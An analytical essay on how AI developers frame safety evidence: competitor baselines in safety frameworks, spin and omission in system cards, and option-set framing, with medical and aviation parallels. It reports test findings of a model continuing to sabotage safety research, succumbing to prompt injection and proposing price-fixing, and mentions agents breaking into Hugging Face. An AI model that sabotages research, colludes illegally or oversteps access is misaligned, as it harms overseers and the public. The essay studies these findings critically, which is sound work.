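A fixed baseline prevents this drift. If the no-AI rate is 10 successes per 1,000 and the limit is three times that rate, a model with more than 30 successes per 1,000 would fail, no matter what competitors had released. The Frontier Model Forum objects that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If somebody published a manual that raised unaided novices from 10 successes to 15, a comparison with the old rate would wrongly attribute the extra 5 to AI.

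The second objection seems manageable, since a developer could measure the no-AI rate again from time to time. The first is more serious because no choice of measurement can fix it. A developer can use a fixed baseline to determine that its model is too risky, but not to decide what to do if a competitor has released a similar model anyway.

### The case for competitor baselines

Companies that want to take competitors into account rely on an argument like this:

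1. A competitor's model already makes the harm possible, and its safeguards are weaker.
2. Keeping stricter safeguards on the developer's own model would therefore do little to reduce the harm.
3. So the developer may relax them.

The argument has some intuitive appeal, because safeguards take money and time, and there is little point in spending them on safeguards that don't make anybody safer. Williams and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that a developer can establish either of the argument's premises.

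The first premise requires a developer to know what a competitor's model can do. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a competitor's model, a developer may have to rely on publicity that exaggerates what the model can do, or on tests that differ from the developer's own. If the developer overestimates the competitor's model, it may relax its own safeguards when it shouldn't.

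The developer also has to know how good the competitor's safeguards are. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't infer all of them from a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI cited its own pause in training as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. That is a problem for OpenAI's framework, which lets the company relax its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor lacks comparable ones.

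A developer might reply that some cases are clearer than others. Companies sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Anyone can download a competitor's open-weight model, test it and try to remove its safeguards, so the first premise is much easier to defend for these models than for those that competitors keep on their own servers.

The second premise holds only if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for this. Attackers must know that the competitor's model can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and two models together must be no more useful than one. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

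The effect of removing safeguards depends on how many attackers would otherwise switch to a competitor's model. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 attackers, 600 use the developer's well-known model and 400 use the competitor's. The safeguards leave the developer's users no more successful than they would be without AI. If nobody switches, there are about 17 successes (6 among the developer's users and 11 among the competitor's). Without the safeguards there would be about 29, an increase of 12. But if all 1,000 attackers would have used the competitor's model anyway, removing the safeguards raises the total only from 28 to 30, which is the 7% increase in the table. Using that figure to justify weaker safeguards relies on the assumption that everybody switches, so a submission that does this should include evidence for it.

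The argument fits accidents poorly. If a competitor's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. The same applies to loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. The second model's marginal risk is therefore nearly as large as the first's, and the first model's existence doesn't justify it. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might interact and make each other more dangerous.

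The conclusion could cause trouble even if both premises were true. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest. They also suggest that a company could be legally liable if it recognized a danger, guarded against it and then weakened its protections because a competitor had done so. They compare this with a worker who got mesothelioma after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have caused it. No single mine could have prevented the disease by protecting him, but in some jurisdictions courts would hold each one liable.

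OpenAI's framework partly guards against the race to the bottom. The company promises to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the competitor it is responding to. If every company did this, none could use the clause to make its safeguards weaker than those of the least careful company. But they could all lower their safeguards to just above that company's level, which might be very low.

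In its defence, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to build protections while others go ahead, the least protected developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This supports continuing development better than it supports weakening a filter, because keeping a filter doesn't usually make a company lose its place at the frontier. The argument still depends on the careful developer doing enough good at the frontier to outweigh the risk it adds, and the developer is not a neutral judge of that.

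Comparative standards have some precedent in other industries, such as a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. But that principle makes existing safety a minimum, while a competitor clause lets a company do less because another company's safety is poor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They note that similar reasoning occurs in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, though those laboratories work under strict outside oversight.

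### What the companies' frameworks allow

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. The clauses differ in what they let a company change:

| Developer and version | What the comparison can affect | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether to go ahead when risk across the industry is high | Report absolute risk, explain the comparison and get extra approval |
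| OpenAI, April 2025 | Which safeguards a High or Critical model needs | Confirm the competitor's position, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | How strongly to protect a model against theft | The model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as a critical risk | The threat could not happen without this particular model |

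Anthropic's clause has changed the most. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones. That is fair, but the conditions for loosening them became much easier to meet in 2024.

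The February 2026 rewrite went further by separating what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit alone to the industry-wide measures. In return, its risk reports must now analyse, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with others, it must also describe how competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own, how this affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

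An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. It applies mainly to models capable enough to automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. But neither commitment applies if even one competitor at the frontier is careless, which is when a company would feel the most pressure to go ahead. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

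GovAI concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The conditions in the table make the clause narrower than Fortune's description suggests. OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026.

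In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed one such clause, written that February, which said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It kept another, which allows it to adjust its security against theft, but changed the models used for comparison. The earlier wording, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it, referred to widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version refers to publicly available models with weaker security, so a model that had already contributed to serious harm could apparently serve as the baseline.

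Meta defines a model's danger partly by whether it would "uniquely enable" a threat. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a test for outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, don't already make possible. If two companies develop equally dangerous models, the first one released might cross Meta's critical threshold and the second might not, because the first is already out. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

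Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what open-weight models already provide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticizes comparisons with earlier AI systems more broadly, arguing that they can lead companies to treat growing capability for harm as acceptable progress, when the aim should be to prevent the harm.

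### What the European code allows

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI distinguishes security, which means protecting a model against theft, from safety. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let a developer take open-weight models into account when deciding how much security it needs. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. It is less clear whether a developer may use a competitor's model to justify weaker protections against misuse or accidents.

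The code also lets a developer skip some of the usual scrutiny, including independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. The reference model has normally been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer has to know enough about it to make the comparison. A competitor clause has no such requirement, so the competitor's model can serve as the baseline even if nobody has judged its risk acceptable.

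Another part of the code makes very fine comparisons harder to rely on. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, and users who get around its safeguards. In the invented example, a reasonable margin would easily exceed the gap of 2 successes per 1,000 between the new model and its best competitor. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave the margin out. They contrast this with aviation in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

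### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 shows how a company can use several baselines in one decision. Releasing weights is hard to reverse, because people keep the copies they have downloaded and can retrain them to remove refusals. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous it could become in the hands of malicious users. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the results.

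The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release.

The comparison with o3 checked the model against a limit OpenAI had set in advance, so the decision didn't rest on competitors alone. The comparison with open-weight models measured the model's marginal risk, which was reasonable for this release because attackers could already download those models. But it couldn't show how much open-weight models had collectively added to what a novice could do. A comparison with 2023-level tools would have addressed that, and would very likely have shown a larger increase, since open-weight models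 had improved a lot in two years. That result might not have changed the decision, because withholding gpt-oss would not have removed the other models from the internet. Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, though, the next developer of an open-weight model could include it in the baseline.

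## Which risks are put first, played down or left out

Besides choosing a baseline, the writer of a submission decides whether to put each result in the headline, the body or an appendix, or to leave it out. Each of these options means fewer readers will see the result than the one before, so omitting a result is the extreme form of playing it down.

Suppose a committee has six members. All of them read the summary, but each has a 30% chance of reading any given page of the body and a 5% chance for any given page of the appendices. If they read independently, a result in the body has an 88% chance of reaching at least one member, and a result in an appendix has a 26% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show that putting a result in an appendix can be closer to leaving it out than to putting it in the summary. Unlike with an omitted result, though, a critic can still find it in the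 submission and show it to the committee.

### Spin in medical research

Medical researchers study this practice as "spin", which is reporting that makes results look better than the evidence warrants without stating a falsehood. Spin is fairly easy to detect in clinical trials because researchers name a primary outcome, such as survival after two years, before the trial begins. Anyone can later check whether the published article leads with that outcome or a more flattering one.

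In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) examined 93 trials, published in six leading journals, that had found no significant effect on the primary outcome. They found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Some authors emphasized a favourable secondary result. Others treated a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments were equally good or that a treatment did no harm, and others stressed the benefits. Most of the spin was mild, and only 5% of the abstracts had a conclusion that ignored the non-significant primary outcome, expressed no uncertainty and didn't call for further trials.

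A more recent study, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026), covered successful trials as well. It found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%) of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. The table shows the types of spin found, with invented examples of how each might look in a system card. Some trials had more than one type.

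| Type of spin | Trials | Possible equivalent in a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic language | 20 | Calling a worse score "encouraging" |
| Emphasis on secondary outcomes | 12 | Opening with the safety test that went best |
| Emphasis on subgroups | 6 | Reporting refusals only in the languages where the model does well |
| Unsupported claims of equivalence | 5 | Reporting "no difference" from a test too small to find one |
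| Blaming the study design | 5 | Dismissing a bad result because the test was unrealistic |
| Selective omission | 3 | Leaving out a test |

Spin was much more common in trials that missed their primary outcome (14 of 22, or 64%) than in trials that met it (9 of 46, or 20%). Non-profit trials had spin more often than trials with industry funding (8 of 12 against 14 of 54), but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the trial's result and other features. Khan and colleagues also found no link between spin and industry funding or declared conflicts of interest.

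These findings suggest that commercial interest may not be the only reason writers present results favourably. A researcher with no financial stake may still badly want an idea to have worked, which is a reason for reviewers to look hardest at the results that disappointed the author. Neither study measured whether spin changed patients' treatment, though Singstock and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it can influence how clinicians interpret a trial.

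### What the FDA saw and what doctors could read

Readers usually can't tell what a writer has left out, but they can with antidepressant studies because a second, fuller record exists. As Begley explains in *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect*, a company seeking US approval for a drug must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all its studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness, but it doesn't have to publish them all in medical journals.

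Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the two records for 12 antidepressants, tested on 12,564 patients. Drug Store News' *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published* gives most of the counts, and simple subtraction supplies the rest:

| The FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
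|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive.

The table also shows that omission and spin contributed about equally to the rise in the apparent success rate. If journals had published the same 51 trials but reported each one as the FDA saw it, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Leaving trials out therefore raised the rate from 51% to 73%, and favourable write-ups raised it further to 94%.

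Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Their comparison also doesn't show that the drugs were useless. The FDA had the full record when it approved them, so its decisions didn't depend on what the journals published. But the published trials gave doctors and patients grounds to think the drugs worked better and more reliably than they did. Someone who reads a system card is closer to the doctor's position than to the FDA's, because outsiders have no complete file they could use to count the tests a developer ran but didn't report.

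### Regressions in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic published a 319-page system card when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a blogger who regularly reviews such documents wrote that he has to skip some parts at this length.

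The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It didn't test the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, beneath a reassuring headline, there were three regressions, or areas where the new model did worse than older ones. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, its defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) were weaker, and it handled conversations about self-harm less well. CAISS called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

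Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) makes it possible to check how far down each result sits:

| Result | Executive summary, pages 3 and 4 | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing sabotage of safety research that testers had begun | No mention | 14% of cases, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8 (page 130) |
| Prompt injection while browsing, with the safeguards then in use | "Broadly comparable" to both older models on agentic safety overall | 6.5% of attacks succeeded, against 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8 (page 97) |
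| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | "Some regressions", which Anthropic had "largely dealt with" | 54% of responses appropriate, against 70% for Mythos Preview (page 79) |

The browsing result fits CAISS's complaint best. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that the model scored between the two older ones on coding and computer use, and that it had the best result yet on an outside benchmark. Both claims are accurate, but Anthropic left out browsing, where attacks succeeded 13 times as often as against Opus 4.8. In a clinical trial, this would count as emphasis on secondary outcomes. By then, Anthropic had built improved safeguards that stopped every attack in the same test, but it was still planning to deploy them.

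The sabotage result is harder to judge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model records in which it had apparently already begun to undermine a research project, to see whether it would continue. The model never sabotaged anything without such records. Anthropic therefore concluded that the result was not "actively dangerous", and pointed out that earlier models had behaved similarly in tests of this kind. The institute agreed that the test had substantial limitations but still called the increase "noteworthy", since a model might start misbehaving by accident in real use and then continue. Dismissing a bad result because of the test's design is on the list of spin types, but that explanation is sometimes correct. The card includes both views. Anthropic mentions the finding without figures on pages 53 and 100, and doesn't give the 14% figure until page 130.

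CAISS's complaint is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic disclosed that regression on the first page of its summary. Chance could also explain the difference between the two figures, whose margins of error are 14 and 13 percentage points, although Anthropic's own experts did find the model slightly weaker. With the instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer app, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time. "Largely dealt with" still slightly overstates the fix, since the added instructions did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as a way of coping.

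Simula's summary says "seven times more likely", which correctly compares 14% with 2%, but it omits that both figures come from cases where the testers had started the sabotage. Someone who read only Simula's page would probably think that the model sabotages research of its own accord. Critics also choose what to emphasize, so an outside review doesn't remove the problem if the next reader sees only its headline.

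CAISS's published highlights also omitted a finding from Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses. Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose price-fixing, and that it called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. Anthropic reported this on page 132 but not in the executive summary. The alignment paragraph of its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That was a fair account of Anthropic's broad automated audit, but Andon Labs had found a partial regression from Opus 4.8.

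Anthropic has a reasonable defence, since all of these results come from its own card, which a more secretive company could have kept short. The summary also includes unwelcome news for the company, such as the statement that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. CAISS found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and similar weaknesses in the transparency of OpenAI's and Google's cards. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its model compares with competitors' and about contamination (test questions leaking into the training data). It also found that Anthropic had stopped publishing some contamination details it used to give.

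The centre's other specific criticism was of a safeguard that made the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. This was a different kind of omission, because the card disclosed the safeguard to its readers but the people affected had no way to learn about it. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card to describe a changed safeguard, which sends such requests to an older model and, in Anthropic's own apps, notifies the user. The card's list of changes records the revision.

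### Risks that frameworks don't cover

Some risks are left out before testing begins, when a developer decides which ones its safety framework will cover. The framework sets no threshold for a risk it doesn't cover, so there may never be a result to report, either prominently or in an appendix.

The organization SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports total scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified, and they tended to work from set categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company that searches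 widely without promising to would still score badly. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, looked at how particular risks get on or off the list. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, he compares the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote for themselves with the documents they wrote to satisfy regulators. He calls a risk that drops out of this machinery an "orphan risk", and the gap between a company's own list and the regulators' list the "safety differential". (Maynard rewrote the paper from a draft by Claude Fable 5, so one of the companies he studied also made his drafting tool.)

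Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, rated the danger that models could change people's beliefs on the same low-to-critical scale as cybersecurity. The April 2025 version dropped the category because it didn't fit OpenAI's new definition of severe harm. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, which have no published thresholds. In May 2026, "harmful manipulation" appeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote for regulators. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime, but someone else had drawn up the list of risks.

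Maynard identifies four filters that a risk has to pass before a company will voluntarily manage it: whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would weaken the company's competitive position. The first three are sensible criteria for a testing programme, but together they favour sudden disasters with countable harm over slow or diffuse harms. The fourth is more suspect because it concerns the company's interests and not the public's.

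A reviewer can't check a company's performance on a risk for which it has published no standard. OpenAI's defenders could plausibly reply that a framework for catastrophes has to exclude something, and that a usage policy may protect people better than a threshold would. But naming a risk at least tends to produce evidence. Anthropic, whose compliance framework has tiers for harmful manipulation, reports in its card that a version of Mythos 5 with reduced safety training completed 67% of the steps in a simulated voter-suppression campaign, while the standard version refused. Listing a risk doesn't guarantee that it will be studied in much depth, though, since OpenAI describes its own work on the category as exploratory.

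### One biology trial in two summaries

Even when a risk is listed and carefully tested, the results can be summarized in two different ways. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory skills that could be misused. The 153 participants attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

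Two writers could summarize the trial like this:

- **Summary A:** AI made no significant difference. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% of those without it.
- **Summary B:** AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

A and B both use figures from the study. A reports the primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. B reports an estimate that pools results from the separate tasks, taken from an analysis the researchers added after seeing the data.

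By medical standards, B is spin. It promotes a secondary result without mentioning that the primary outcome showed no significant effect, or that the 95% interval around the 1.4 runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. A can be spin too if the reader takes it as evidence that AI is harmless, since treating a non-significant result as proof that a treatment does no harm is one of the strategies Khan and colleagues looked for. The percentages in A are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success among the AI users would have made the groups practically equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so the trial couldn't rule out AI nearly doubling the completion rate.

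A is the fairer of the two because it follows the choice the researchers made before they saw the data, but a reviewer needs more information than either gives. A fair summary would state that few novices in either group completed the process and that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on completion. It would also state that a later analysis suggested a modest benefit on individual tasks but did not establish one, and that the participants used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

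An AI developer that hopes to show its model is safe benefits from a null result, and a smaller trial is more likely to produce one. A drug company, by contrast, needs a positive result, so a small trial is a risk for it.

### The foam slide on Columbia

None of the evidence so far shows that the order of facts in a document changed a safety decision. Official inquiries into two engineering disasters come closer to showing this, because investigators could reconstruct who knew what and when.

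About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers tried to estimate whether the damage could let in hot gas on the way down. They titled one slide with the claim that test data indicated "conservatism" about foam penetrating the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, which sounds like a margin of safety. They noted in the slide's last lines that the piece of foam was far outside the range of the tests. They estimated its volume at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in the tests. Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

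The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized the slide in its 2003 report, drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that lives were at stake. Its most important fact was in the least prominent place, so the slide could fail to convey the danger even if everything on it was true.

It is doubtful that the slide changed the decision. Managers had turned down the engineers' requests for images of the wing by 22 January, two days before the engineers presented their analysis. The mission's managers then heard an oral summary of the analysis, so the slide's layout could have affected them only through the person who briefed them. The board found that NASA had grown used to foam strikes on earlier flights and that managers had come to see them as a maintenance problem. A slide headed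 "Our tests tell us almost nothing about a strike this large" might have reopened the question, though managers had largely made up their minds. The board concluded that a rescue could have been feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough. The slide probably cost NASA one of its last chances to reconsider, a smaller role than popular accounts give it.

### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

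Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving a control surface on the tail.

In its 2020 report, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2013 discussion at Boeing about how to present its MCAS software. Staff worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might make certification and pilot training more demanding, so they proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. This is a rare case of emphasis framing in which the motive was written down. The committee also found that Boeing hadn't told the Federal Aviation Administration about a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS malfunction and judged the result catastrophic.

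In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, to work at low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. That year a senior Boeing pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, and it didn't require simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the people who set the training requirements said they didn't.

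The evidence that presentation changed the decision is much stronger for the Boeing 737 MAX. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, they would probably have demanded a special review of its new use of the tail surface. When the FAA allowed the plane to fly again in 2020, it required simulator training, which it had not done before. But two crashes had happened since the original approval, so better information alone can't explain the change.

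However, full information allows a regulator to make a different decision but doesn't guarantee that it will. After the first crash, the agency knew what MCAS could do, and its own analysis estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Part of the case goes beyond framing. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials responsible for training requirements, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Calling MCAS an addition to an existing system was a choice of emphasis, but withholding information about its new capabilities from officials who needed it was closer to a false statement, because the earlier description was no longer true.

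### When leaving something out is justified

No developer can report everything, and some omissions protect people. Anthropic gave its reasons for leaving things out when it asked Claude Mythos Preview to check a draft of the card's alignment section. The company didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it couldn't support with reasonable confidence.

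Security is a strong reason to withhold methods but a much weaker reason to withhold results. A public document shouldn't include a working jailbreak, but reporting that testers found one, and how long it took them, rarely helps an attacker much. Security can also justify limiting a result to reviewers with clearance, but it doesn't justify removing the result from every version. The same applies to most commercial secrets.

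The length of a full report can justify a short summary, but it doesn't determine which results the summary should include. A developer with room for only five results could pick the five most likely to make a reviewer hesitate. Length doesn't explain why Anthropic's summary included a record score on one prompt-injection benchmark but left out the browsing result. Putting everything in the body is also a poor remedy, because each extra page makes the information on the others harder to find.

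Relevance is the hardest defence to assess, because the developer usually judges what is relevant. A reviewer can ask whether the developer would have left the result out if it had been good. If Mythos 5 had been seven times less likely than its predecessor to continue sabotage, that figure might well have appeared on page 4. A developer could reduce suspicion by deciding before the tests which results will go in the summary, much as medical researchers name their primary outcome before a trial. It can also state the bad result plainly, as Anthropic did in its card for the later Mythos 5.1, describing the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

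Mythos Preview's review described the draft as fair. This is weak evidence because the model is Anthropic's own product, and Anthropic thought the review slightly too positive. The review is still useful because it reveals that Anthropic had anticipated some of the regressions as likely consequences of decisions to improve the model in other ways. The card doesn't explain the reasons for those decisions. An outside reader could have found every regression in the 319 pages without learning that Anthropic had expected some of them.

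## The choices put before the decision-maker

The people who write a submission usually also draw up the list of choices for the committee. This list, called the option set, includes whatever happens if the committee makes no decision. Even when drafters describe every option accurately, they can steer the decision by choosing the default, adding an option that nobody is meant to pick, or leaving out an option the committee might have chosen.

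### What happens if nobody decides

A default is the outcome that applies when nobody acts. Suppose a developer has scheduled a model release for 1 October, and a safety committee of six can stop it by majority vote. If the committee splits three to three, the release goes ahead. If the release instead needs a majority in favour, the same split blocks it. If each member voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, the committee would tie 31% of the time, and the default would decide the outcome.

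Defaults also matter when there is no tie. Departing from one takes effort and exposes a person to blame, and many people read the default as a recommendation. *Implications of behavioural economics for public regulation* (Szkudlarek, 2025) reports a hypothetical exercise in which Polish regulatory officials chose to make no decision more often than people outside regulation did. Whether this tendency makes a regulator cautious depends on the default. Indecision delays a model's release if the regulator must approve it, but lets it go ahead if the regulator only has a limited time to object.

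American drug law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default by requiring FDA approval before a new drug could be sold. The older kind of default still applies to human trials, which a company can generally begin 30 days after filing unless the FDA stops it.

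OpenAI's framework makes caution the default, at least for the most dangerous models. Because the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, the framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This requirement applied without proof that Astra was dangerous.

OpenAI made a similar switch in its research clusters after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused all frontier-model runs in those clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload to determine which could safely resume. Researchers now needed clearance to restart a run, whereas before the breach a run would presumably have continued unless somebody stepped in to stop it.

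### An option that nobody is meant to choose

Suppose a board is considering two release plans, called Fast and Careful, and the drafter can add a third. The figures are invented:

| Plan | Delay before release | Expected serious incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 weeks | 8 |
| Careful | 10 weeks | 3 |
| Possible addition, if the drafter prefers Fast | 4 weeks | 9 |
| Possible addition, if the drafter prefers Careful | 12 weeks | 4 |

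With only Fast and Careful on the list, the board has to decide whether avoiding five incidents a year is worth eight more weeks of delay. Reasonable directors could disagree about that.

Now the drafter adds the plan with a 4-week delay and 9 incidents, which might rely on a weaker filter that takes longer to install. It is worse than Fast on both delay and incidents, but it is quicker than Careful. Of Fast and Careful, only Fast is now better than another plan in both respects, so a director looking for a reason to choose between them has one for choosing Fast. Adding the plan with a 12-week delay and 4 incidents instead would give the director the same reason to choose Careful.

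Psychologists call the added plan a decoy, and its effect asymmetric dominance, because one of the original options is better than it in every respect and the other isn't. A decoy gives the board no reason to change its mind about the original pair, because each extra week of delay still means 0.625 fewer incidents a year, whichever decoy is listed.

Huber, Payne and Puto demonstrated the decoy effect with consumer choices in 1982. The effect is well known, but it depends on how the options are presented. In 2014 Frederick, Lee and Baskin found it when they described options with numbers, but mostly failed to find it when people saw pictures or experienced the options. Boards usually see release plans as dates and figures, which is closer to the conditions where the effect appears. Szkudlarek also found that officials frequently changed their choices in an experiment with decoys. No AI developer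 is publicly known to have put a decoy in a submission. A drafter could also include one unintentionally, for example by keeping an early plan on the list after a better version had replaced it.

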